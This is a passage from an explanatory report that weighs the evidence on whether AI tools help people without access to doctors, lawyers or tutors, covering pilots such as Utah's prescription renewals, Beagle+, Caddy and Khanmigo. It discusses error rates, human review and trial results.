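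Someone who has only a thorough, consistent note can't tell whether it describes the wrong illness. At Penda, reviewers found both the 16% fall in diagnostic errors and the better plans in the trial by reading records. The improvements may be real, but their size is less certain than it might seem from the number of visits.

Abaluck and colleagues also examined whether health workers filter out bad advice from an AI model. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers accepted about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that helped. These workers had a three-year diploma and were seeing patients they would often have referred to a doctor, so more experienced clinicians might choose better. Still, a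 trained person's review protects patients less than it seems to if that person can't tell good advice from bad.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah has gone further than Kenya or Nigeria by letting AI make some medical decisions on its own. The state can exempt a company from certain rules for a limited time while it studies the results. In January 2026 it announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose system renews prescriptions. The service isn't free, but Doctronic charges patients only $4 per renewal.

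The system can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs. The state hopes that people will miss fewer doses and that doctors will spend less time on paperwork.

According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician has to check the AI's first 250 prescription renewals in each drug class before the patient gets them. After that, the AI can send renewals to the pharmacy by itself, and doctors review a random sample of about 10%.

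Checking 250 renewals will usually catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake in 1% of renewals, the checks would have about an 8% chance of finding none (0.99²⁵⁰). If it made one in 1,000 renewals, that chance would be about 78%. Doctors might find such a mistake later in the 10% sample, but by then some patients would have taken the wrong medicine.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reported. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed the prescription and the physician would not have. According to a State of Utah presentation, the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each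 other, and most of the disagreements involved mild risks. But these results are hard to interpret because the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, which is why the state has brought in an outside evaluator. The state also removed one drug from the list.

There was even less evidence on benefits. About three months into the pilot, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence that patients were better off. The office had scheduled most measurements of patient benefit for later phases. So far it had heard anecdotes, for example that people liked being able to ask questions at any hour and in their own language.

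Doctors objected to the pilot early on. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called on the state to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. This was true, but it addressed only the first phase, and the pilot is meant to reach the later ones. The American College of Physicians argued more specifically that a renewal is often a clinical decision. A patient who asks for more blood pressure tablets may have new symptoms or be overdue for a blood test, and the request may be the only chance for anyone to notice.

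How much the AI can detect depends on the information it has. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed requiring access to the patient's existing health record against the fact that clinicians often have little information when they renew a prescription (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The state has since tightened the pilot's requirements on records.

### Babylon Health

Public health services have adopted AI before. Babylon Health, a London company founded in 2013, offered a chatbot that asked about symptoms, along with video appointments with doctors. From 2017, patients in London could register free with its NHS practice, GP at Hand, and more than 100,000 eventually did. Babylon also signed up more than two million people in Rwanda, where doctors are scarce, and had a ten-year agreement with the government there.

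In 2018 Babylon announced that its AI had outscored the average trainee on questions like those in the British exam for family doctors. In *The Lancet* that year, Fraser, Coiera and Wong replied that the company's evidence didn't show that the system would outperform doctors in any realistic situation. The Oxford study later tested much more capable models and found the same gap between results on exam questions and results with real users.

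Babylon went public in 2021 at a value of about $4 billion and ran out of money less than two years later. Another firm took over its British practice, but the Rwandan service closed. Neither this financial collapse nor Babylon's millions of registrations are evidence of how good its medical advice was. Much of what patients valued may not have been AI, since in Rwanda they mostly talked to nurses and doctors on ordinary mobile phones. A health service can close for reasons unrelated to health, so a government needs a plan for the patients who have come to rely on it.

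### Compared with what?

As in Rwanda, many people who use such services have no doctor to compare them with. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that AI's advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than what a second cousin would say. OpenAI reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. About 70% of these conversations take place outside clinic hours, and about 580,000 messages a week come from places more than half an hour from a hospital, according to company figures reported by Digital Health Insights (2026).

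The effect of a flawed service depends on what its users would have done without it. For example, a chatbot might send 80 of every 100 people with an emergency to hospital. If 90 would have gone without it, ten fewer people get the care they need, but if only 50 would have gone, 30 more do. The same chatbot could therefore do harm in a city with a good telephone advice line but save lives in a village without one.

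People who can open a chatbot can usually open a search engine too, so search is usually a fairer comparison than no help at all. The Oxford study found that chatbots had no advantage over it. The case for chatbots is stronger for people who struggle to read official websites or can't find one in their language, but the study didn't examine them separately. Even people who correctly learn that they need care today still have to find someone to provide it. If chatbots send many people to the doctor who could have stayed at home, as ChatGPT Health did in the Mount Sinai test, everyone will wait longer.

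Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard, advises people not to use it to decide whether something is an emergency. He recommends using it just before or after an appointment, to prepare questions or understand what the doctor said. This seems sensible for people who have an appointment, but it offers little to those who don't, and backers of free AI medical help make their strongest claims about that group.

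The alternative is clearer for tools that clinicians use. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the OECD's mostly rich member countries, so for a patient in Nairobi the alternative to a clinical officer with AI is a clinical officer without it. The Penda trial compared the two. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system, so a tool that makes existing care a little better could matter as much as one that reaches new patients.

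Without AI renewals, some patients in Utah may run out of medicines such as antidepressants because they can't get an appointment. Up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The department has begun a second pilot, with a company called Legion Health, for psychiatric refills. The figures published so far compare the AI's decisions with a physician's. To find out whether the pilots help these patients, the state would also have to count missed doses and hospital visits among people who had to wait for a doctor.

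## Can AI give legal help to people who have no lawyer?

Low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems, such as evictions, debts and divorces, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed*. The corporation funds legal aid groups across the United States, but they lack the resources to help everyone and turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them. The 92% figure comes from a 2022 study and was up from 86% five years earlier, according to Hagan and Groff's *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap* (2024). In the same study, 74% of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem in a year and 39% had five or more, according to Prairie State Legal Services' *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022).

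In 2026 a single person who earns more than $19,950 doesn't qualify for this aid, but many people who earn well above that limit can't afford a lawyer.

In England and Wales, the charity network Citizens Advice advised 2.8 million people in 2024, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. Demand had risen with the cost of living, and a shortage of experienced supervisors kept clients waiting. The 2.8 million figure counts only people who received advice, so it can't be compared with the American 92%.

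As with medical help, an AI service only has to leave people better off than what they would otherwise use. Several services now give accurate legal information, but there is very little evidence on how their users' cases turn out.

### Why law is hard for a chatbot

A chatbot may answer a legal question using the law of the wrong place. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 whether a worker who shouted "I resign, effective immediately" at a manager and walked out still had a job. GPT-5.5 began its answer by assuming that the worker was in California, an assumption a worker in Ohio might not notice. LawNow, a Canadian legal magazine, warns people in Alberta that AI tools may give them the law of British Columbia, Ontario or the United States.

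The right answer also depends on facts that the person may not think to mention. Escher and colleagues asked four attorneys to review ten chatbot conversations each, on immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. The attorneys' main complaint was that the chatbots didn't ask for essential facts. In immigration cases, the chatbots therefore gave muddled lists of options, some with missteps that would make a migrant more visible to officials seeking to deport them. People with medical symptoms similarly left out important details when they used a chatbot.

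Law also has binding deadlines, and someone who misses one in a deportation case may have no way to undo it. Mistakes can stay hidden for a long time, because a person who files a badly argued court document can't easily tell it from a good one and may learn of the problem only when a judge rejects it.

### Alaska's probate assistant

In January 2026 Alaska's courts released the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a free chatbot about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The project was supposed to take three months but took well over a year, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026).

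AVA uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer from the court's web pages, and links to the pages it used. Early versions still gave answers that weren't based on those pages. When the team asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project, said the team had trouble with hallucinations in every model it tried. The team also had to remove AVA's condolences, because testers were tired of hearing them from everyone.

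To check AVA's accuracy, the team wrote 91 questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. Staff had to review every answer by hand, which took so long that they cut the list to 16 questions, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). The short list mixes basic questions, complicated ones and some that AVA had previously got wrong. It is reasonable for checking whether an update has broken something, but it measures accuracy poorly. A chatbot that got one in ten answers wrong would have about a 19% chance of answering 16 random questions correctly (0.9¹⁶), and less than a 0.01% chance of answering all 91 correctly. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the court may also have outside organisations audit AVA's answers and publish a report, which would be more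 informative.

The delays also changed AVA's purpose. Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, wanted it to work like Alaska's family law helpline, where staff give callers guidance on their situation. She told NBC News that the team wasn't confident a chatbot could do this yet, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. AVA therefore explains procedures and finds forms, but doesn't tell people what to do in their own case or review their completed forms.

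The software costs about 11 cents for 20 questions under one setup. Most of the effort went into checking the answers, and the team expects to keep checking them as companies retire old models and release new ones.

### Beagle+ in British Columbia

The People's Law School, a Canadian non-profit that teaches the public about law, did not launch its chatbot, Beagle+, until it was much more accurate. Beagle+ draws its answers from the school's own websites. According to the school's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (2025), the chatbot scored 70% for accuracy in April 2023, 80% that October and 90% in December, and the school launched it in February 2024 at 99%.

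The school tested it on 42 difficult questions from real people. Eight concerned risky matters that its websites covered well, and another eight concerned matters that they didn't cover at all, to see whether the chatbot would admit it. Three lawyers marked each answer for safety, meaning legal accuracy on points that could affect someone's rights or next steps, and for value, meaning how well it helped the person act. People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) gives results for seven versions, including these four:

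| Version (2023) | Safe answers | Unsafe or very unsafe | Very valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first instructions | 35 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4, second instructions | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, third instructions | 40 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, third instructions | 41 | 1 | 25 |

GPT-4 was already giving safe answers to nearly every question when the lawyers rated only one answer very valuable, so an accuracy score alone would not have shown most of the later improvement in value. The school adjusted its instructions while using the same 42 questions, so the final scores may be somewhat inflated.

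Its check after launch is more convincing. Lawyers read every conversation the public had with Beagle+ and judged 99% legally accurate. They addressed about half of the remaining conversations by improving the web pages and the other half by changing the chatbot's instructions. For example, Beagle+ now asks which level of court is involved when the user hasn't made that clear. But the lawyers work for the school, and they can judge an answer only against what the user typed. If a tenant forgot to mention a signed agreement, the answer could look accurate and still be wrong for that tenant.

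In 2024, 79% of users who gave feedback found Beagle+ helpful. The school compares this with a national survey in which 77% of Canadians found legal professionals helpful, but people take harder problems to lawyers and expect more from them.

Lawyers were still reading every Beagle+ conversation in August 2025, when People's Law School was testing AI to share the work (People's Law School's *Beagle+ is generating attention* (2025)). By January 2026 Beagle+ had handled more than 15,000 conversations, and reviewing the ones that software flagged took less than half of one full-time job, according to Citizen Portal's *Legal-tech panel lays out practical testing methods for AI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a panel discussion. That is only about 20 conversations a day. A national service couldn't have lawyers read every conversation, so the most important errors would be those the software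 failed to flag.

### Caddy and the supervisor's check

Citizens Advice gave its chatbot to advisers rather than to the public. When an adviser can't answer a client's question, they put it to Caddy, an AI tool that searches GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance and drafts a reply with links. A supervisor edits the draft and approves or rejects it. The adviser then explains the approved answer to the client. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) explains that this process also fits the British accreditation rules for immigration advice, because a supervisor at an accredited organisation takes responsibility for the answer.

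In a pilot at six offices, supervisors approved 80% of Caddy's drafts without changes. Advisers got a checked answer in about four minutes, down from ten. In the pilot's randomised trial, advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as those without it to say they felt confident in their advice, according to the British government's project page, *Caddy*. They were also one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. The results cover more than 1,000 calls (UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*).

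The evidence that AI saves time is fairly solid, and saving time matters when clients are waiting on the phone. The other results are advisers' opinions, and an adviser can be confident in a wrong answer. Nobody tracked whether the clients kept their homes or got their benefits.

The supervisors rejected or changed one draft in five. Some of those drafts may only have needed more context, but without a check, advisers could have passed on the bad ones. Stanford Law School reports that problems commonly came from vague questions and from gaps in the two websites Caddy could search. A supervisor's approval also doesn't prove that a draft was right. Health workers in Nigeria were barely better than chance at telling good AI advice from bad. Supervisors at Citizens Advice may do better, since they have more experience than the people they supervise.

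Human review may be getting less strict. In the pilot, a supervisor had to review every answer. *Building better frontline services*, a more recent government page, describes a tool now used in over 40 offices that sends answers for human checks "when needed". Some advisers had asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that might one day feed a chatbot for clients. The pilot's results are evidence for Caddy with a supervisor, but they would be weak evidence for that chatbot.

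British debt advisers have also tried using AI to draft the letters that confirm what they told a client. In two pilots that produced over 500 letters, more than 45% were ready to send unchanged and another 47% needed at most two or three minutes of editing, according to Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*. The adviser who held the conversation can check the letter from memory, which is much easier than checking a point of law.

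### Legal aid lawyers with AI tools

AI might also help people without a lawyer by letting legal aid lawyers take on more clients. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 legal aid workers up to two months of access to paid AI tools. Afterwards, 90% said they were more productive, and 75% planned to keep using the tools. They mostly used them for lower-risk tasks such as summarising documents, writing first drafts and turning legal language into plain English.

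Only a quarter of participants reported a medium or high gain, according to Law360's *Study sees promise for gen AI tools in closing justice gap*, and all of them were judging their own productivity, so the 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Chien and Kim randomised only who received extra support, including office hours and examples from colleagues. Those who received it did significantly better on a range of measures. Women had been far less likely than men to use or value the tools beforehand, but by the end there was no clear difference. The study is good evidence that support helps lawyers use AI, but it doesn't show how many more clients they can serve.

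Legal aid groups that turn away 49 of every 100 eligible people would have to serve nearly twice as many (100 ÷ 51) just to help everyone who already asks. Chien and Kim themselves expect more from tools that legal aid lawyers design for the public than from giving AI to the lawyers.

Lawyers' AI research tools have improved enough since 2024 that error rates from that year are out of date. Vendors were then promising "hallucination-free" legal citations, but *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was still better than GPT-4 on its own. By October 2025, the testing company Vals AI had found that both legal and general AI tools were more accurate than lawyers at legal research (Above the Law's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal And General AI Now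 Outperform Lawyers* (2025)). But tools in a research test are given the legal question to answer, while a tenant with an eviction notice often doesn't know what to ask.

### What happens in court

Many people without lawyers already use general-purpose AI for legal help. A tenant named White used AI to organise her case and understand court procedure, and got her eviction notice overturned, according to HSJ Chronicle's *Self-Represented Litigants Turn to AI as Legal Shortcut*. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems, found about 20 accounts of a good outcome for every bad one. However, people who lost may be less inclined to post, and nobody verified the results. Even in these accounts, success was less common against an opponent with a lawyer (26%) than when neither side had one (50%).

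Many more people now go to federal court in the United States without a lawyer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) compared court records from 2019 and 2025 in 89 districts, leaving out prisoners' cases. Cases in which at least one party had no lawyer rose 62%, while cases in which everyone had a lawyer fell 3%. The increase was largest in the types of lawsuit that need the most drafting, as one would expect if people were using AI to draft their filings.

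Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked at how such cases end. He scored complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, on three signs of AI writing: even sentence lengths, words that AI models overuse, and varied vocabulary. Among complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, he then compared those with high scores to the rest. All came from civil rights and certain other statutory cases, and none used a court form.

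| | Likely AI-drafted | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, of cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The complaints that looked more like a lawyer's work were dismissed more often, and that gap is unlikely to be chance. They also won less often, but we can conclude almost nothing from that difference because they had only about three wins in 47 judgments, compared with 28 in 333 for the other complaints.

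The figures don't show that AI made anyone's case worse. AI may have made it easy to file weak claims that people wouldn't have filed before. Some people will also have used AI without leaving obvious signs, and some complaints from before ChatGPT scored just as high. The figures also leave out cases that are still open, and a case that survives takes longer to finish than one that a judge dismisses.

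Comparing AI users with other people who sued also doesn't account for people who wouldn't have sued without AI. Cohen-Sasson points out that if more people file and the win rate holds steady, more people win. Almost 80% of the likely AI-drafted complaints came from plaintiffs who hadn't appeared in his sample before, so the increase isn't just a few habitual litigants filing more. But the growth doesn't seem to come mainly from the poor. As the number of self-represented plaintiffs rose, the share who had their court fees waived fell from 42% to 36%.

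Online self-help harmed tenants in Arizona, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025). Researchers sent tenants a link to a website where they could look up their case, explore defences and automatically fill in an answer to the landlord's claim. The website didn't use a chatbot, but it offered much of the help that legal chatbots are meant to provide. Only an experiment could settle whether AI help improves people's results, and the Arizona study is a good reason to run one.

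*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) describes a trial with tenants in Los Angeles that is due to end in December 2027. The researchers plan to count how many tenants file an answer, lose by default, find a lawyer or face an order to leave. Nobody has reported results of this kind for AVA, Beagle+ or Caddy.

### Invented citations and a "robot lawyer"

A chatbot that drafts a legal argument may cite a court decision that doesn't exist. The citation has a plausible name, date and court, so it looks real. A lawyer would check it in a legal database, and should get into trouble for failing to. Self-represented litigants often lack both database access and legal training. Escher and colleagues cite research in which people skipped outside checks or just asked another chatbot.

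The opposing lawyer or the judge then looks for the case and can't find it. Judges have penalised self-represented litigants for citing invented cases, and even a litigant who isn't penalised loses an argument and some credibility. The likely AI-drafted complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study also had more citations, which means more to check. Still, the attorneys who reviewed chatbot conversations for Escher and colleagues were more concerned about missing facts. A court can detect an invented case, but a judge may never hear about a defence that the chatbot didn't ask about.

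Companies can also mislead people about what their product can do. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and hadn't employed attorneys to check its legal features. In January 2025 the commission approved an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

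The order is about advertising. A free chatbot whose maker promises nothing could give the same bad advice without breaking it.

### Information or advice?

American states regulate the advice itself by banning the unauthorised practice of law, which broadly means that only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. Anyone may give general information, such as "Tenants can contest an eviction by filing an answer with the court." But telling a tenant "Your landlord never fixed the heating, so raise that as your defence" counts as advice.

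AVA and Beagle+ give legal information rather than legal advice. Beagle+ can explain rights and discuss options, but it can't tell people what they should do or assure them that a rule applies to them, according to People's Law School's *Beagle+*.

General chatbots often give legal advice when asked for it. Escher and colleagues built a test from 65 court cases about unauthorised practice of law and ran it on 23 models. They retold each client's situation in the first person and made three requests for the kind of help that had got a non-lawyer into trouble. The models gave legal advice in 58% of responses, and newer models gave it more often. The requests were designed to elicit advice, so 58% isn't the rate in everyday use. A language model marked the responses, and its marks agreed only moderately well with those of human experts.

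Company policy seems to matter. Anthropic told its models in its 2023 guidelines to avoid appearing to give specific legal advice, but in the 2026 version it compares them to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. In a test by Escher and colleagues, Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave advice about 36 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it, though other differences between the models could also explain the gap. At the time of the test, Haiku was the default for free users and Fable was the top paid model, so people who paid got more advice.

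Courts have not settled whether any of this is illegal. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT can't practise law because it is a tool, not a person. Courts have usually looked at what someone did for the client instead of how they did it. In 1999 a federal court found that a program for writing wills and similar documents was practising law, and Texas responded by exempting software that carried a disclaimer.

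People who want to relax the rules against unauthorised practice argue that the rules protect lawyers more than the public. Most people with legal problems can't afford a lawyer, so banning a chatbot from advising them may leave them with nobody to ask. Lawyers file more of the complaints about unauthorised practice than consumers do, and most enforcement officials report few serious injuries to consumers in a given year. The low number of reported injuries is weaker evidence for chatbots, because someone who loses a case after bad advice may never find out that the advice was the reason.

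Defenders of the rules point to the protections that come with a lawyer's licence. A lawyer has to be competent, loyal and discreet, and a client can sue for malpractice. A chatbot's user generally has none of these protections, and what they type isn't confidential in the way a conversation with a lawyer is. Escher and colleagues want authorities to enforce both these rules and consumer protection law against AI companies. They add that it is unclear whether chatbots leave people better off than no help.

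Careful services that give legal information but not advice are also less useful, because users must work out for themselves how a rule applies to them, which is often the part they needed help with. Marz originally wanted AVA to help with that. The attorneys faulted chatbots for not asking about people's circumstances, but a chatbot that asks and then tailors its answer comes closer to giving legal advice.

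Some reformers therefore propose exempting chatbots that pass an independent check, and Chien and Kim suggest a voluntary seal of approval for legal aid bots. This would suit Beagle+, which covers one province's law and has lawyers who keep its sources up to date. Certifying a general chatbot would be much harder because it answers questions about any country's law and changes every few months.

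## Do free AI tutors help pupils learn?

People usually want a correct answer from a tax or legal chatbot, but a pupil also has to solve the next problem without help. AI tutoring has produced gains in several trials, mostly where a teacher or human tutor was closely involved. A two-year trial in ordinary American schools found only a small gain, and pupils used the AI so little that it may not have caused the gain.

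### Answers and hints

An ordinary chatbot will solve an equation for anyone who asks. A chatbot designed for teaching can run on the same model, but its developers instruct it to offer a hint or a question instead of the answer, then wait for the pupil's next step.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two versions of GPT-4 help at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They split about 50 classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils, into three groups. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help. During practice, one group had a plain GPT-4 chat window. Another had the same model with the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes and an instruction to give only hints. The third had books and notes.

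| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were very successful.

Practice scores were misleading because they measured what the pupil and the chatbot could do together. The most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", and a pupil who copies the reply skips the problem-solving that the exam will test. Bastani and colleagues think this did more damage than the chatbot's mistakes, even though the chatbot got the practice problems right only 51% of the time. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but that could make copying more tempting.

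The hints prevented the harm, but pupils who had them did no better in the exam than pupils with books. The pupils with hints believed they had done significantly better, and those with the plain chatbot didn't realise they had done worse. Pupils' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether a tutor helped them.

### Does a plain chatbot always do harm?

Plain chatbots have also helped students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On tests without AI, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later.

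Most of the AI users worked with the chatbot, typically by asking it to explain concepts, but about 9% had it do the work for them. Those students handed in better essays than students without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote without it a week later. This fits the Turkish result, but the group was probably only about seven people, and they chose for themselves how to use the chatbot.

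The tasks may explain much of the difference between the two trials' results. The Turkish pupils were solving problems with a single answer, which they could copy, while the undergraduates had to make sense of a subject, and an explanation helps with that. University students can also do worse with AI, though. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Maryland in which 15 of 30 professors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their courses. Their students became less engaged and got lower grades.

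*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so the evidence is weaker than a trial's, but it covers nearly three years of ordinary use.

### How large are the gains?

Researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically fall from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of a class of 30 past three or four classmates, while a gain of 0.08 moves the pupil past about one.

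According to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), human tutoring raises scores by roughly 0.3 on average, while maths practice software from before chatbots typically raised them by 0.05 to 0.20.

De Simone and colleagues reported a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations in the World Bank's trial in Nigeria, as large as that from human tutoring. Pupils used Microsoft Copilot in after-school English classes guided by teachers. Because they got extra lessons and a teacher's attention along with the chatbot, it's unclear from the trial how much each contributed. The result is good for the programme as a whole, but it would be a mistake to expect the same gain from giving pupils access to the chatbot alone.

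In a trial across eleven schools in Ghana, a maths tutor called Rori, which pupils use through WhatsApp, produced a gain of about 0.36. Pupils there also used it at school, in two sessions a week. Earlier software tended to help most where the teaching it replaced was especially weak, so neither figure is a good forecast for richer countries.

### AI tutors with a human check

The main British trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by teams at Google and the maths platform Eedi, reports the results. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or an online chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, Google's LearnLM model drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil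 saw it.

| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on second try | Correct on first question of next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human check | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat the written hint on the second try. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over the human tutor on the next topic is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. That measure also relies on a single question in the following unit, so it can't show what pupils remembered months later. Oreopoulos and Low note that the platform presented the AI tutor to pupils as human, so pupils who know they are talking to a machine might try less hard.

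Supervising tutors approved 76% of LearnLM's drafts with at most a trivial change, such as deleting an emoji. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful in the 3,617 drafts. They most often stepped in over pace, because LearnLM continued with probing questions after pupils had understood the point or run out of patience. One tutor said pupils "lost complete interest in the question".

The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* cite the trial as a sign that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". I don't think the trial supports that, because LearnLM never worked on its own, and its supervisors changed about a quarter of what it wrote.

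*Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) describes a larger trial that Eedi has since registered. Eedi planned to assign about 1,200 pupils to written help, a human tutor or one of two supervised AI tutors from April to June 2026, and to use an independent maths test. One of the AI tutors would also have data on the pupil's past mistakes. If that data improved scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the trial would have only about a 59% chance of detecting the improvement. No results seem to be public yet.

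Another approach is to give the AI to the tutor. Stanford's Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to a human tutor during a session, and the pupil never talks to it. In a trial, it raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and pupils of the least experienced tutors gained the most. This could make inexpensive tutors better, but every pupil would still need a human tutor.

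*StudentBench* (2026) found more encouraging results for AI that replaces the tutor. In the study, 2,383 people worked on questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, with an AI tutor, an expert human tutor or no tutor. The gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent. One AI tutor cost about half a cent for each percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human. However, people who volunteer for GRE practice are not much like 13-year-olds who have fallen behind in maths, and that difference matters in the next trial.

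### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo is the AI tutor of Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers free online lessons. It gives hints and asks questions instead of giving answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They believe their experiment is the largest and longest on AI tutoring in public schools.

Year groups were randomly assigned either to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily maths catch-up sessions or to keep their usual sessions. In 14 of the 18 schools, the usual sessions also included practice software without an AI tutor.

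Being in a year group chosen for the programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. For pupils who took part for the whole second year, the estimated gain was 0.14 standard deviations, equivalent to moving up one to two places in a class of 30. The programme cost about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars, so even a small gain is good value.

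But Khan Academy practice seems to produce about the same gain without the AI, perhaps because pupils seldom use it. By the second year, 96% of pupils had tried Khanmigo at least once. But records of their messages show that the typical pupil sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised, and consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

The messages themselves were mostly brief:

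- 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, such as a number.
- 24% were clicks on suggested prompts.
- 15% contained a mathematical question or some reasoning.
- 13% were low-effort replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer.
- 9% were off-task, including requests for jokes and raps.

Khanmigo asks questions that have short answers, so a bare answer isn't necessarily a sign of laziness. Still, only about one message in seven fit what people imagine when they hear "a personal tutor for every child". The trial can't show how well Khanmigo teaches pupils who talk to it properly, because so few did.

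### Getting pupils to use it

The usual obstacles were already gone in Tennessee, where the software was free and part of a compulsory session with a teacher in the room. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils' use of it didn't detectably change. Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most pupils, who often struggled to put their confusion into a question. Khan Academy has since redesigned the product so that Khanmigo is active throughout practice.

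Researchers saw this pattern before AI and call it the five-percent problem because, as a rule of thumb, only about 5% of pupils use educational software as much as its makers recommend. Published successes often come from this unusually keen group.

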